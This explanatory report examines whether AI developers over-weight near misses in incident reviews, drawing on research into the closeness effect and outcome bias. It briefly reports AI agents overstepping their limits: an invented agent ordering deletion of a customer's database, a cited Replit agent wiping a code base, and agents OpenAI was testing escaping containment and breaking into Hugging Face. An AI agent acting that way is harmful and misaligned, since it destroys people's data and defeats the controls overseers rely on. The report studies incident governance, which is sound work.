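# Are near misses over-weighted in AI developers' incident reviews?

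## What a near miss is and what over-weighting one would mean

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in harm but did not, either through luck or because something stopped it. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long collected reports of near misses, reasoning that they often have the same causes as accidents and let people learn about those causes with less harm. Companies that develop AI systems now have near misses too, and must decide how seriously to take each one. Psychologists have found that people imagine an alternative outcome more readily, and react to it more strongly, when it nearly happened. This is called the closeness effect. If it also affects the people who review failures at AI companies, they may give near misses too much weight compared with events that did harm. There are also reasons to expect them to give near misses too little weight.

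### One agent, three endings

Suppose a software company gives an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, here by running commands) access to its customers' data so that it can clear out old files. The agent misreads an instruction and issues a command to delete a customer's entire database. In one version, a scheduled check finds the command in the queue and holds it for a human. In a second, the check fails to catch the command, and the database survives only because its server happens to be down. In a third, the check fails in the same way but the server is running, and the database is deleted.

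The example is invented but plausible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a real case in which an agent from the coding company Replit wiped a firm's code base during a test run.

The completed deletion is a harm event, meaning that the harm occurred. The other two endings are near misses. All three involve the same hazard, a condition that could lead to harm whether or not anything has gone wrong yet. Here, an agent that sometimes misreads instructions has permission to delete data, which was also true the week before, when nothing happened. Wei and Heim point out that people find hazards and near misses in different ways. A company can find a hazard by testing or auditing the system, but it can find a near miss only after the system has acted, and only if somebody notices. In the version with the dead server, the only trace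 might be one failed command among thousands.

A precursor is a near miss or lesser failure of a kind that can lead to a serious harm event. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, describes near misses as often early warnings of failures that later do significant harm. Not every near miss is such a warning. If the agent had been about to delete a folder of test records, the event would hardly point to a catastrophe. A precursor can also do some harm itself. If an agent wrongly deletes a single customer's record, the deletion does a little damage and is a sign that more could follow.

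The two near misses in the example deserve different treatment because a safeguard worked only in the one where the check holds the command. In the other, the server happens to be down, and the company cannot count on another outage next time. Wei and Heim define a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not, generally because of circumstances outside the system's control. Both cases fit this definition, since the agent caused neither the check nor the outage, so the category includes successful safeguards as well as luck.

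Real events are also harder to sort than invented ones. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes real harm to an uninvolved company, but limited monetary harm and no physical injury. The break-in was therefore a harm event, and arguably also a near miss for much greater harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the boundary between a realised incident and a near miss as one of the field's unsolved questions. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), definitions of an AI incident differ in how close an event must come to harm before it counts.

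An engineer at the company then enters the event in the incident log, the organisation's running record of failures, alerts and near misses. Someone gives it a severity grade, which determines who hears about it and how much work follows. If the grade is high enough, a team writes a post-incident review of the event, setting out what happened, why, and what will change. Sidhu and colleagues describe severity levels as a way of routing alerts to the right response, and note that the AI industry has no standard classification of incidents. The same failed deletion could therefore rank as urgent at one developer and routine at another without either breaking a rule.

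### Four things that "weight" can mean

A company over-weights an event when it gives the event more attention, a higher severity grade or more remedial work than the event's evidence about future harm justifies. Attention means the hours people spend on the event, how many people take part and how much of the written review it fills. The severity grade is a formal decision that people can make in a minute. Remedial work means the changes the company then makes, such as narrowing the agent's permissions or adding a second check on deletions. All three depend on how likely the company thinks it is that an agent will destroy a customer's data in the coming year, and on how far the event has changed that estimate. The company may never write this belief down.

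An organisation can give a near miss too much weight in one respect and too little in another. After the night of the dead server, the engineers might talk of little else for a week, while the person who fills in the form assigns the lowest grade because no customer lost anything. Management might then order better monitoring of the server, leave the agent's permissions alone, and revise no estimates. The near miss would have received a great deal of attention but too low a grade, and the remedial work would have addressed the wrong problem. Whether the company seemed to "over-weight near misses" would depend on which record one checked.

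The estimate of risk matters most because it is the standard for judging the rest. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the probability that a system fails, P(F), from the probability that a failure turns into harm given how much the system does on its own, P(H|F,A). Multiplying the two gives the probability of harm. All three endings of the example are the same evidence about P(F), since the agent issued a destructive command in each. They differ in what happened next. The check worked when the command was held in the queue, but it failed in exactly the same way when the server was down and when the deletion went through. Those last two endings are therefore nearly equal as evidence about next month's risk, even though a customer lost data in only one of them. A company that reacts strongly to the ending where the server was down is not necessarily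 overreacting.

Near misses and harm events should be compared as single events, or as groups of events that carry similar evidence, rather than by their totals. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1 per cent did major harm, and another estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. Nobody knows whether AI systems have similar ratios. If they do, near misses could fill most of a developer's log and take up most of its review time even if each one got far less attention than it deserved.

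Clean-up work can also be mistaken for the weight a company gives an incident. After a real deletion, the company has to restore the data, answer the customer and perhaps pay compensation. A near miss requires none of this work, and the work isn't a judgement about future risk. If we measured weight by staff hours without subtracting clean-up, harm events would almost automatically appear to get more weight than near misses.

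### Two rival predictions

If the closeness effect governs reviews, vivid near misses will get more than their share of effort. A likely example is the deletion that failed because of a dead server. Everyone at the company can picture the empty database, and only one unrelated fault prevented it. *Simplicity Effects in the Experience of Near-Miss* (2011), a study of what makes such experiences intense, counts near misses among the main sources of strong emotion. Drawing on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Carol Varey, it adds that people treat the closeness of the missed outcome as an objective fact, even though that outcome never occurred. The study also found that probability matters relatively little to the feeling. Reviewers who relied on that feeling could misjudge an event, because the weight it deserves depends heavily on probability. They would spend more effort on the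 failed deletion than on a duller event that provides at least as much evidence, such as an agent misfiling one invoice in a thousand for six months and costing customers money.

The rival prediction comes from outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known at the time. Reviewers with this bias would log the failed deletion as a non-event, or even a success. Because nobody lost any data, they would find the decision to give the agent broad permissions acceptable, though they would have called the same decision reckless if the server had been up.

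In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) describe a closely related process in whole organisations, which they call false assurance from prior success. Their main example is NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had recorded erosion of the seals in the booster rockets, but each safe return made the next flight easier to approve. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies reason the same way when they release a model, see no disaster, and take that as proof that both the model and its tests were sound.

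Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they are arguing by analogy and have no conclusive evidence. They say the public facts they rely on, such as the departures of safety researchers and revisions to safety policies, also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. The evidence needed to tell these two explanations apart does not yet exist. Their argument therefore supports the second prediction only as a reasonable expectation about AI developers.

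The two predictions only partly conflict. The closeness effect concerns the difference between an outcome that nearly happened and one that was never near, while outcome bias concerns the difference between an event that did harm and one that did not. A company could show both tendencies by ranking the completed deletion above the lucky escape, and the lucky escape above a hazard that an auditor found on paper. The predictions conflict over whether the lucky escape gets more or less weight than its evidence justifies, and a ranking alone cannot settle that. The two tendencies may also affect different kinds of weight. It seems quite possible that a frightening near miss dominates conversation for days and still receives a low grade, because the grading form has a field for damage but not for how frightening the event was.

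### What nobody has measured

No study seems to have tested whether the closeness effect shapes AI developers' incident logs or reviews. A small search in December 2026, with four queries on the preprint server arXiv, two on the web and one of news, found none. Only one of the arXiv queries named the effect, a web query that named it failed, and no query covered PubMed, an index of medical research, so a study that uses another name for the effect could exist. For now, anyone who claims that AI developers over-weight or under-weight near misses is extrapolating from other people and other workplaces.

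The closest thing to direct evidence is an experiment in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), in which participants rated an AI system meant to spot people on or near train tracks. They gave it their lowest ratings, an average of 44.8, when it missed someone on the tracks right in front of the train. The average was 75.0 when it missed someone equally close to the train but outside the danger zone. So people do mark an AI system down more when its error comes closer to causing a death. But the participants were not developers reviewing their own system, and the result doesn't show that they marked it down too much, since missing a person on the tracks is more dangerous and deserves a lower rating.

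Better evidence is scarce mainly because the logs are private. Fischer and Presta (*AI Goes Off Script*, 2026) observe that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits. Arnold and Llerena call reporting almost entirely voluntary and expect most incidents to go unreported. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of the recent break-ins by AI agents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Near misses are even less likely to become public this way, because there is no victim with a reason to disclose them.

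Public databases do not fill the gap. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that they usually lack the sensitive material that would explain an agent's failure, such as its written reasoning. The companies' published policies do not fill it either. Sidhu and colleagues compared the public safety frameworks of eleven developers and found a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents in about half of them, but they warn that such documents do not reflect the full scope of internal practice. A company can promise investigations in its policy without revealing which events it investigated or for how long.

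The remaining evidence is indirect. Experiments can isolate the closeness effect and outcome bias, but usually in people with no stake in the system they are judging. Hospitals, airlines and other industries have years of near-miss records, but their staff work with machines that fail in more familiar ways. The most relevant evidence is the reviews that AI developers choose to publish. In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, for instance, OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But that review exists because the break-in happened. In July, Arnold and Llerena wanted to know, among other things, whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents beforehand. Without the log, outsiders can't know how many such signals a company records in an ordinary month or what happens to those that don't lead to an incident.

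Outside evaluators may eventually be able to test either prediction, but they would need to see the close calls that a company graded as minor and then forgot, as well as those it chose to investigate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes pilot projects in which independent assessors examined how Anthropic and OpenAI use their own models internally. The pilots suggest that giving assessors this kind of access is feasible, but they were limited in scope and left out some safety-critical parts of the companies' internal use.

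## Why outcomes that nearly happened are easier to imagine

The best-known demonstration of the closeness effect is a story about two men at an airport, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1982. The men share a limousine from town, get stuck in traffic and arrive thirty minutes after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Kahneman and Tversky asked 138 people which man was more upset, and 96 per cent chose the one who had missed his flight by five minutes.

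Two men are delayed in traffic and miss their flights, one by five minutes and the other by half an hour. Both suffer the same loss, and both expected it because they knew they were late, but people tend to think the man who missed by five minutes will be more upset. Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, explain this by how much each man has to change in his imagination to catch his plane. A gap in the traffic might have saved the first man five minutes, but the second has to imagine a larger change to save half an hour.

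On their account, people compare an outcome with alternatives to it. They remember some alternatives from similar occasions and construct others by changing a detail of what happened. If a better ending comes to mind easily, the real one seems abnormal, and people react more strongly. The man who missed his flight by five minutes can easily picture himself in his seat, and the contrast upsets him. When no alternative comes readily to mind, the outcome seems inevitable and upsets people less.

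Kahneman and Miller call the standard of comparison a norm. They argue mainly that people build it after the event, so their sense of what was normal can differ from any judgement of probability. They define an outcome's normality as how readily it comes to mind, divided by how readily the most available outcome does, which gives a number between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, the normality values of rival outcomes need not add up to 1, so one can rise without another falling. A reviewer could find a disaster easier and easier to picture without finding the harmless outcome any less normal, and could do the same for every event in the log.

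### What makes an alternative close

In this theory, an alternative seems close if people can imagine it by changing a detail they find easy to change. To look for such details, Kahneman and Tversky used a story about a Mr Jones, who dies when a drugged teenager runs a red light and hits his car. In one version Jones has taken an unusual route home, and in the other he has left work early. Participants then completed the "if only" thoughts of his family and friends. More than 80 per cent of the answers that mentioned his route or timing changed the unusual detail back to the normal one.

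People also find it easier to imagine someone doing better than someone doing worse. In an unpublished card-game study that Kahneman and Miller describe, participants could reverse the result by changing one card. A significant majority strengthened the losing hand instead of weakening the winning one.

The agent's command to delete a customer's database failed because the server was down, which is the unusual detail in that case. By this reasoning, a reviewer who imagines the server working normally should easily picture the database deleted. If a scheduled check had held the command instead, the reviewer would have to imagine a check that usually works failing on that occasion, which is harder. Norm theory thus suggests that people will picture the disaster more readily after a lucky escape than after a safeguard has worked. This is an inference from the theory, not a finding about reviewers.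 If it holds, the closeness effect would push extra attention towards lucky escapes, which deserve more of it than successful safeguards do.

Attention also affects what people change when they imagine a different outcome. Kahneman and Miller gave participants a story about Helen, who pulls out to pass a truck and heads straight for another car. A collision looks inevitable but doesn't happen. When participants explained how the drivers had avoided it, a substantial majority credited Helen, whom the story was about, although the other driver could just as well have swerved. In the same way, a log entry written from the viewpoint of the engineer on duty could lead reviewers to give that engineer too much credit and overlook whatever else prevented the harm.

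### How people judge that something "almost" happened

In 1990 Kahneman and Carol Varey distinguished two kinds of chance that might lie behind the word "almost". Disposition is how likely an outcome was before the episode began, and propensity is how likely it looks as the episode unfolds. A reliable footballer has a strong disposition to score from a penalty, but once the ball is heading for the post it has a propensity to miss. Kahneman and Varey argued that people judge whether something "almost" happened by its propensity and largely ignore its disposition.

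If they are right, the order in which people learn the facts should matter, even when the facts are the same. Eighty-two psychology students gambled small sums of real money on a computer game that flipped three coins and paid out if all three matched. Every losing result was one coin away from a win. When the coins appeared one at a time, students agreed more strongly that they could have won when the third coin was the odd one out than when an earlier coin was. When all three appeared together, the position of the odd coin made no significant difference. The students had no rational basis for the distinction. The order had a less clear effect on their feelings and behavior than on their beliefs. Disappointment did not differ reliably between the two versions of the game, and students did not bet less when the odd coin came last.

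A disaster may seem closer when a post-incident review describes events chronologically, with safeguards failing one after another until the last one holds, than when it lists the same failures in no particular order.

Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum (2016), in *Understanding "Almost"*, ran four experiments to test more exactly what people mean by closeness. In the first, 40 participants looked at drawings of a boy throwing a ball towards a target area and rated how far they agreed that the ball "almost reached" it. Some drawings had a wall in front of the target. A ball that rolled along the grass and stopped at the wall could be very near the target, but the boy would have had to throw it much harder to get it over the wall. A ball thrown high that ended up in the same spot needed only a little more force. Participants were more willing to say that the high throw "almost reached" the target.

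To model this, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum rebuilt each drawing in a physics simulator and calculated the smallest extra push that would have put the ball in the target area. This measure of causal distance correlated with the ratings at 0.94, compared with 0.82 for distance on the ground. So most people judge that an outcome almost happened if a small change to its cause would have produced it.

They also doubted that people ignore prior expectations. In their second experiment, they told participants whether the boy normally hit the target, but this had no effect. In the third, they made the information harder to overlook by showing each darts player's practice throws beside the throw that counted. On a scale from −50 ("missed") to 50 ("almost hit"), ratings averaged about 8 for players who had practised badly and −12 for those who had practised well. Even when the dart landed far from the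 centre, 15 of the 40 participants leaned towards "almost hit" for a bad player, compared with 5 for a good one.

This evidence suggests that a team that had thought a failure impossible will more readily say it almost happened than a team that had predicted it for months. Some of that difference is reasonable, because a surprising event should change people's estimates more. But the team that predicted the failure may treat the event as one more time when nothing happened.

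In the fourth experiment, participants judged whether one thing "almost caused" another. They watched clips in which a white billiard ball might knock a black one through a gate. They said the white ball almost caused the black ball to go through if the black ball came close and would clearly have missed without the white ball. Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum predicted these ratings from a separate group's answers to two questions: how close the outcome had been, and what would have happened without the white ball. The answers accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the ratings. When the balls never touched, participants tended to reject "almost caused", even in clips where a slightly different path would have sent the black ball in. The same habit could lead reviewers to pass over a fault that affected nothing this time, even though a small change would have made it destructive.

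People also distinguish between what almost happened and what easily could have happened. In four preregistered experiments with 1,228 participants, judgements of "almost" depended more on whether the outcome had been possible at all than on small differences in its probability, whereas judgements of "easily could have" followed probability throughout. The wording of a review form may therefore matter, because answers to "Did we almost lose the database?" are less likely to track the probability that should determine an event's weight than answers to "How easily could we have lost the database?"

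*Simplicity Effects in the Experience of Near-Miss* goes further and puts a number on the feeling. In its simplest test, a dot travels along a strip and stops outside the winning zone, and participants rank how disappointed the player would be. The model measures how unexpected an event is, U, as the information needed to produce it minus the information needed to describe it, both in bits. For a dot that stops δ cells short of the zone on a strip of L cells, the result is approximately:

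U = log₂(L/δ) − 1

On a strip of 48 cells, missing by one cell gives 4.6 bits and missing by two gives 3.6, because each doubling of the gap removes one bit. The formula subtracts 1 because the dot could have moved left or right. At the end of the strip it could have moved only one way, so the value for a one-cell miss rises to 5.6 bits.

The model explains why the same odds and the same gap can produce different degrees of disappointment, but it gets two rankings wrong, both involving winning zones split into several pieces. It also does not specify how unexpectedness combines with prior probability to produce emotion. Its tests cover only bad luck, in which a player narrowly misses a prize. The paper assumes by symmetry that the model also applies when a player narrowly avoids a loss.

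### Whether the feeling changes decisions

Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland made the classic attempt to connect feeling with decisions in 1986 experiments that Kahneman and Miller describe. Participants believed they were helping victim compensation boards learn what the public thought. They read about a man who survives a plane crash in a remote area but dies of exposure on his way to safety. He gets within 75 miles of safety in one version and within a quarter of a mile in the other. Participants recommended significantly more compensation for his family in the quarter-mile version.

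A companion experiment varied how unusual the circumstances were. In the scenario, a man is shot by a robber either in his usual shop or in one he chose only because his usual shop was closed. Participants recommended over $100,000 more in compensation for the man shot in the unfamiliar shop, although they judged the chance of being shot to be equally low in both.

That robbery result has not held up well. Kutscher and Feldman (2018), in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, ran two preregistered replications with 342 people each. The standardised differences in compensation were 0.09 and 0.05, against 0.36 in the original, and neither was statistically significant. Participants still expected the man in the unfamiliar shop to feel more regret, with differences of 0.50 and 0.56. Two other stories from norm theory, which ask only about feelings, replicated almost exactly. In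 one, 81 per cent of participants, compared with 82 per cent in the original, thought that a driver who had an accident on an unusual route would be more upset than one who had an accident on his regular route.

Kutscher and Feldman had to reconstruct the robbery story because the original paper did not print it, so a difference in wording could explain the failure. However, both studies in *A Tale of 2 Curries* (1992) did find that people awarded more compensation when unusual circumstances had preceded an accident, and set a harsher fine for whoever had caused it. None of this work retested the plane crash experiment, which is the one about closeness itself.

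Still, the split between regret and compensation might also appear in companies. Kutscher and Feldman think people who set compensation may try to be objective, as a judge or jury would. An engineer who assigns a severity grade does something similar, so how close an incident came to harm may affect the grade less than it affects how the team feels.

The airport story probably also exaggerates how large the effect would be at work. Each reader compares the two travellers and judges who is more upset, which makes the five minutes stand out. Kutscher and Feldman point out that such comparisons tend to produce much bigger effects than experiments in which each person judges a single case. Reviewers usually judge one event at a time. In *The Bidirectional Relation Between Counterfactual Thinking and Closeness, Controllability, and Exceptionality* (2022), Xie and Beck add that the effect may be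 weaker, or absent, when people live through an event instead of imagining it. Many reviewers do something in between, since they work on the system but reconstruct the event from its records.

Xie and Beck's experiments show that the wording of an account can make an event seem closer to happening. They took a story about a missed flight, removed the information about how late the traveller was, and added a comment from him. Participants inferred that he had come closer to catching his plane when he talked about how things could have gone differently than when he only described what had happened. Several such remarks had no more effect than one. A person who writes "if only the check had run a minute earlier" in an incident log may therefore lead colleagues to believe that the company nearly prevented the harm, regardless of the timestamps.

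### Near misses are the mirror case

The missed flight, the fatal crash and the lottery player's disappointment are all bad outcomes that nearly went well. They prompt upward counterfactuals, which are thoughts about how things could have gone better, typically beginning "if only". A near miss in an incident log is a harmless outcome that nearly went badly, so it naturally prompts a downward counterfactual, a thought about how things could have gone worse, such as "it could have been a disaster". *For Better and For Worse*, a study of frequent gamblers, cites several experiments in which people spontaneously produced upward counterfactuals after failures and downward ones after successes.

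The classic closeness effect therefore predicts the most intense "if only" reasoning about harm events that somebody nearly prevented. It does not predict that developers will over-weight near misses. Suppose the agent deletes the database at 2.00 and an engineer who has spotted the problem revokes its permissions at 2.05. That deletion should upset the team more than one that nobody noticed until the next day, although the customer has lost the same data. Closeness could distort the reviews by giving some harm events too much weight compared with others. The airport story is about a bad outcome that did happen, so it is not evidence that close calls get too much attention.

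A near miss usually includes a failure. On the night of the dead server, the database survived but the check did not work. A reviewer who treats the check as the outcome will have upward thoughts ("if only it had caught the command"), while one who treats the database as the outcome will have downward ones. That choice may influence whether the team takes the event as proof that the system copes or that it almost failed.

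The opposite case has received less study, but Wu, van Dijk and colleagues (2017), in *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near-misses*, tested both in the same game. Fifty-one students at Cambridge bet on a wheel with segments for winning, losing and breaking even. Sometimes the spinner stopped in a break-even segment just 1.8 degrees from a penalty (a near-loss) or a jackpot (a near-win), and sometimes it stopped 45 degrees from either. All of these results were worth nothing. On a nine-point scale, students rated themselves 0.68 points luckier after a near-loss than after a clear break-even, and 0.66 points less lucky after a near-win. The two effects were thus opposite and about equal in size.

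A second experiment, with 104 students in China, suggests that much of this depends on watching the danger approach. The type of break-even result explained about 18 per cent of the variation in felt luck among students who saw the wheel slow down, but only 2 per cent among those who saw just its final position. An engineer who watched the delete command run and fail might feel much luckier than a colleague who found the failed command in a log the next morning.

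Wu and colleagues found that the feeling also showed in students' behaviour, though less consistently. In the first experiment, near-losses as a group did not change how much students bet next. But students bet more, and felt luckier, after the spinner had passed through the penalty and stopped just beyond it than after it had stopped just short.

A narrow escape can seem lucky and still make the risk seem higher. Xie and Beck describe a scenario by the psychologist Karl Teigen in which two people are walking together and an icicle hits one of them. In hindsight, participants often judged that the person who escaped had been more likely to be hit than the person who was. It is easy to imagine the icicle hitting the unharmed walker, which appears to raise estimates of the risk. The finding is the best evidence in this section that closeness might lead people to over-weight a near miss, because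 it concerns estimated probability as well as emotion. However, participants were reading about strangers and had no system to repair or decision to make.

### Relief or alarm

Whether a near disaster feels like good or bad news depends partly on how people respond to the disaster they imagine. They may compare it with what really happened, which psychologists call contrast, and feel relieved. Or they may react as if it were real or on its way, which psychologists call assimilation, and feel alarmed. McMullen and Markman (2001), in *Affective Impact of Close Counterfactuals*, propose that contrast dominates when an episode is over and assimilation when it continues.

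Part of their evidence comes from newspaper reports of American basketball playoffs between 1985 and 1998. They found 35 statements, mostly from players and coaches, that combined an imagined alternative with a feeling. After the last game of a series, 15 statements showed contrast and 6 showed assimilation. After the first game, 5 showed contrast and 9 showed assimilation. They also asked 70 students to read an account of half a basketball game from a fan's viewpoint and rate their feelings out of nine. At the end of the game, students felt better when their team won by one point (8.1) than when it won by fifteen (7.5). At half-time, they felt worse when their team led by one point (4.9) than when it trailed by one (6.4).

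In *Past and Future Implications of Near-Misses and Their Emotional Consequences*, Zhang and Covey (2014) object that the half-time result may have little to do with imagined alternatives. The score carries over into the second half, so a team with a one-point lead really is in danger of losing. They designed experiments in which the near miss left the objective position unchanged. In the first, 35 students read about a football match in which an attacker narrowly misses the goal while the scores are level. The defenders, like a company after a near miss, have narrowly avoided harm. When the shot came two minutes before the end, 76.5 per cent of students thought the defenders would be in the better mood. When it came eight minutes after kick-off, only 38.9 per cent thought so. Half the students who read about the early shot gave reasons to do with the rest of the match, compared with 6 per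 cent of those who read about the late one.

Their second experiment gives the theory less support. Ninety-six students judged how contestants would feel after winning or losing a basketball-throwing game by one point or by fifteen. According to the theory, relief should have made the narrow winner happier than the clear winner when the game decided the contest. Instead, students thought the narrow winner would be less happy, whether or not more games remained. The gap was larger when the contest would continue, which fits the idea that people fear the next round. But the students' estimates of how easily the result could have gone the other way mostly did not explain the emotions they predicted. Zhang and Covey suggest that some of the effect may come from comparing oneself with the other contestant.

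McMullen and Markman speculate that imagining a worse outcome may alarm people more readily than imagining a better one gives them hope. Someone almost killed in a car accident is likely to feel shaken, but someone who almost avoided an accident gets little comfort from having come close. If they are right, the worst near misses might frighten people even after the danger has passed, while milder ones might leave them feeling lucky.

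An incident can feel finished to an AI developer while the risk behind it remains. On the morning after the server outage, the agent still has permission to delete data and still sometimes misreads instructions, so the company is like the team with a one-point lead at half-time, and alarm is reasonable. But once the server is running again and someone has marked the log entry as closed, staff may think about the outage as players think about the last game of a series, although the agent will receive its next instruction within minutes.

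## Why a close call often reassures people

Relief after a narrow escape matters mainly when people then fail to fix whatever went wrong. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures, because managers count a near miss as a success and feel safer after it.

They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert the failure. The agent's delete command that failed because the server was down fits this definition, but the command that a scheduled check held in the queue does not. Their results therefore don't show that people misjudge safeguards that worked.

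### The lucky manager

In their first study, participants rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful space mission, a near miss or a failure. The participants included students as well as NASA employees and contractors, whom one might expect to look past a lucky result. Participants rated the manager who had a near miss similarly to the one who succeeded, and both ratings differed significantly from those of the manager who failed.

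This is outcome bias. The participants seem to have judged the manager's decision by how it turned out. An outsider could reasonably take a lost spacecraft as a sign that somebody had made a mistake, but the result adds little for people who already know what the manager decided and on what information. The bias is easy to see in near misses because they combine a good result with evidence that luck produced it.

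It is less clear which manager they misjudged. If they had looked only at the decisions, they would have rated all three managers alike, but they could have done so by being either harder on the lucky manager or kinder to the unlucky one. Dillon and Tinsley want people to judge the lucky manager more harshly. They argue that when managers aren't held accountable for near misses, both the manager and the organisation lose a chance to learn. But if reviewers at an AI company blame people too much after a harm event, a mild review of the failed deletion could be about right. The gap between the two reviews would then exaggerate how far the company discounts its near misses.

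### Feeling safer at the same odds

Praise for a lucky manager becomes dangerous if people take more risk afterwards, which Dillon and Tinsley examined in a second set of studies. In one study, both groups received data on failures, and one group also read a paragraph with near-miss information. Across these studies, near-miss information led people to choose a riskier option because the risk seemed lower to them.

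Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt less at risk after near misses without necessarily lowering the probability they gave to failure. They favored this explanation over Bayesian updating, which means revising a probability in light of new evidence. Under that alternative, a sensible observer who sees a machine survive several bad days may conclude that such days are less dangerous than they looked, which can make a riskier choice reasonable.

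They therefore distinguish felt risk from calculated risk. Calculated risk is the statistical estimate, which people reach by applying rules, as in arithmetic. They speculate that felt risk comes from association, in which one thought calls up another. On this account, people associate the hazard with the memory of escaping unharmed, so it feels less dangerous even though their statistical estimate hasn't changed.

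A company that looked only at its written estimates could miss such a change. Suppose an engineer estimates a 3 per cent chance that an agent will destroy a customer's data this year, and gives the same figure after the failed deletion. The engineer might still approve permissions that would have seemed reckless a month earlier. An auditor would have to look at the approvals to find the change, because the two estimates would be the same.

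Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, traces the riskier choices to base-rate neglect, which means paying too little attention to how often something generally goes wrong. According to construal level theory, people can think about the same thing more or less concretely, and they give more weight to the details of a case when they think concretely. A post-incident review is very concrete, since it often follows one event minute by minute. If Kirshner is right, a detailed review could distract readers from how often agents issue destructive commands.

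### Storms that missed

After their work on spacecraft, Dillon and Tinsley studied hurricanes with Cronin. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011) first examined decisions about flood insurance. People with information about an earlier near miss were less likely to buy it. This held for members of the public and for people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. A press release on Newswise describes the second group as experts in the field and adds that some participants chose no insurance at all. Professional knowledge of risk evidently did not prevent the effect, which is a reason to doubt that engineers are immune to it.

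The second study asked whether people would evacuate ahead of a hurricane, and varied the statistical probability of damage. Near-miss information still had a strong effect, which makes it harder to argue that people relied on past escapes only because they had no better information.

Evidence from real storms and floods is more mixed. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) cites field data from 1978 suggesting that people whose homes escaped flood damage by luck later let their insurance lapse. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a contrary case. In 1996, Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina, where some people had already evacuated, and struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the earlier, needless evacuation played only a minor role in whether people left.

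*Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct study of a real near miss. It surveyed 871 residents of flood-prone areas of Florida by telephone over five days in 2019, while Dorian, a Category 5 storm, threatened to hit them. The storm never made landfall in Florida. In a second survey several months later, participants from 255 of the same households reported less worry about flooding than during the threat.

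A drop in worry after a hurricane is weak evidence of complacency, because worry should fall once the threat is gone. Only a measurement from before the storm could show whether it fell below its starting point. An AI company that surveyed its staff during an incident and again a month later would have the same problem.

### Two readings of the same escape

Near misses do not always reassure people. Dillon thinks every near miss is open to interpretation, because people can take it as evidence that the threat is serious or that it is irrelevant. People who favor a resilient reading see the escape as proof that the system copes, while those who favor a vulnerable reading see it as proof that the system almost failed.

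In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tested how people's interpretation of a near miss affects their later decisions. The scenarios were evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water, and participants varied in their real expertise with these hazards. People who interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger of later situations and made riskier choices, such as taking no precautions. Interpreting it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect and made people more willing to take precautions.

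How people interpret a near miss depends largely on whether the account draws attention to harm. A near miss that did no damage can make the hazard seem less threatening. An account that emphasizes what could have happened, or includes some visible damage, makes people think about their vulnerability. For example, one engineer could write in the incident log, "Delete command failed; no customer data lost," while a colleague could write, "Agent tried to delete a customer's whole database; server happened to be down." Both entries are accurate, but these findings suggest that the first would leave readers more relaxed about the agent's permissions.

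Whether near misses are over-weighted depends partly on how much more cautious people become when they see one as a sign of vulnerability. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) compared three groups facing a hurricane threat. People who had heard about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who had heard about none, or about one with conspicuous bad consequences. The harmless near miss thus reduced caution below its ordinary level, but it is much less clear that the alarming kind raised anyone's caution above that level. Seeing a near miss as a sign of vulnerability may do little more than cancel the false comfort, which would restore ordinary caution and so would not count as over-weighting.

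In the same experiment, people's appetite for risk did not depend on what they had heard, but their general optimism varied with the kind of near miss, and this difference helped to explain their decisions. Those who had escaped without obvious signs of damage felt more optimistic and protected themselves less.

Dillon and her colleagues believe that a near miss, through memory, changes people's sense of the danger or the consequences, but not their estimate of how likely the event is. If so, repeating the odds to people who feel safe will do little good, and Dillon suggests that they may need more information about possible harm.

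Dillon's claim that a harmless near miss lowers people's estimate of a threat's impact, but not of its likelihood, is plausible but unsettled. In the press release on the 2011 studies, Dillon said that people who have had a near miss may come to see good outcomes as "more of a sure thing", which sounds like a change in perceived likelihood. Judgements of likelihood also shifted in Teigen's icicle scenario, where people thought the walker who escaped had been more likely to be hit, although they were judging a past event and Dillon is concerned with future threats. An AI developer whose severity form scores likelihood and impact separately could test the claim by checking its own records to see whether only the impact score falls after a harmless escape.

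### Who sees a warning

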